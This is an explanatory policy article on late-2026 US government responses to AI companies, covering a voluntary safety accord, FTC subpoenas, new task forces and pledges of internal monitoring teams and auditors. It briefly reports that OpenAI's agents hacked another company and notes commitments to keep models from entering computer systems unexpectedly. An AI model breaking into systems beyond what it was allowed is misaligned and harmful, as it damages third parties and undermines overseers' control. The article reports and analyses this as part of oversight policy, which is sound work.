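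Early in the year, the Pentagon used its buying power when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors but did not visibly slow the company's research, which METR found had sped up.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The next day, news broke that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* says the investigation would probably cover harm from rogue AI systems, after OpenAI's agents hacked another company in the summer. A few days earlier, Trump had said that he would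 "only encourage AI", but that the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies would rein it in if necessary.

The FTC's investigation has more force than the accord. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency sent both companies civil subpoenas in October for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to seek testimony from their top executives. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before on consumer protection grounds. The FTC acted about three months after OpenAI disclosed the summer's hacking, while Parliament took eight years to regulate the East India Company after the company took over Bengal's taxes. But the subpoenas only require the companies to hand over information and don't require them to change how they build AI.

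The government also created new bodies to coordinate its policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton would lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it would organise criminal and civil cases involving AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force's founding memorandum cites the president's aim of keeping America the world leader in AI, and lists misuse by foreign states among the dangers.

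Officials met the accord's signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of its models. Each would also announce a process for making sure its models did not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies would set minimum internal standards and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

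None of these measures used the Defense Production Act to take over a developer's computing power or direct its work. If the companies keep their promises, outsiders will at least know more about what they are building, which could help the government step in before a company becomes too powerful to control. The deadlines had not yet passed in early December, so it was too early to judge whether the companies would meet them.

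A developer could keep every promise in the accord and satisfy the FTC, yet still refuse to serve a foreign ministry. In the November chip rules, the US government used its authority over companies to help preserve the country's lead.
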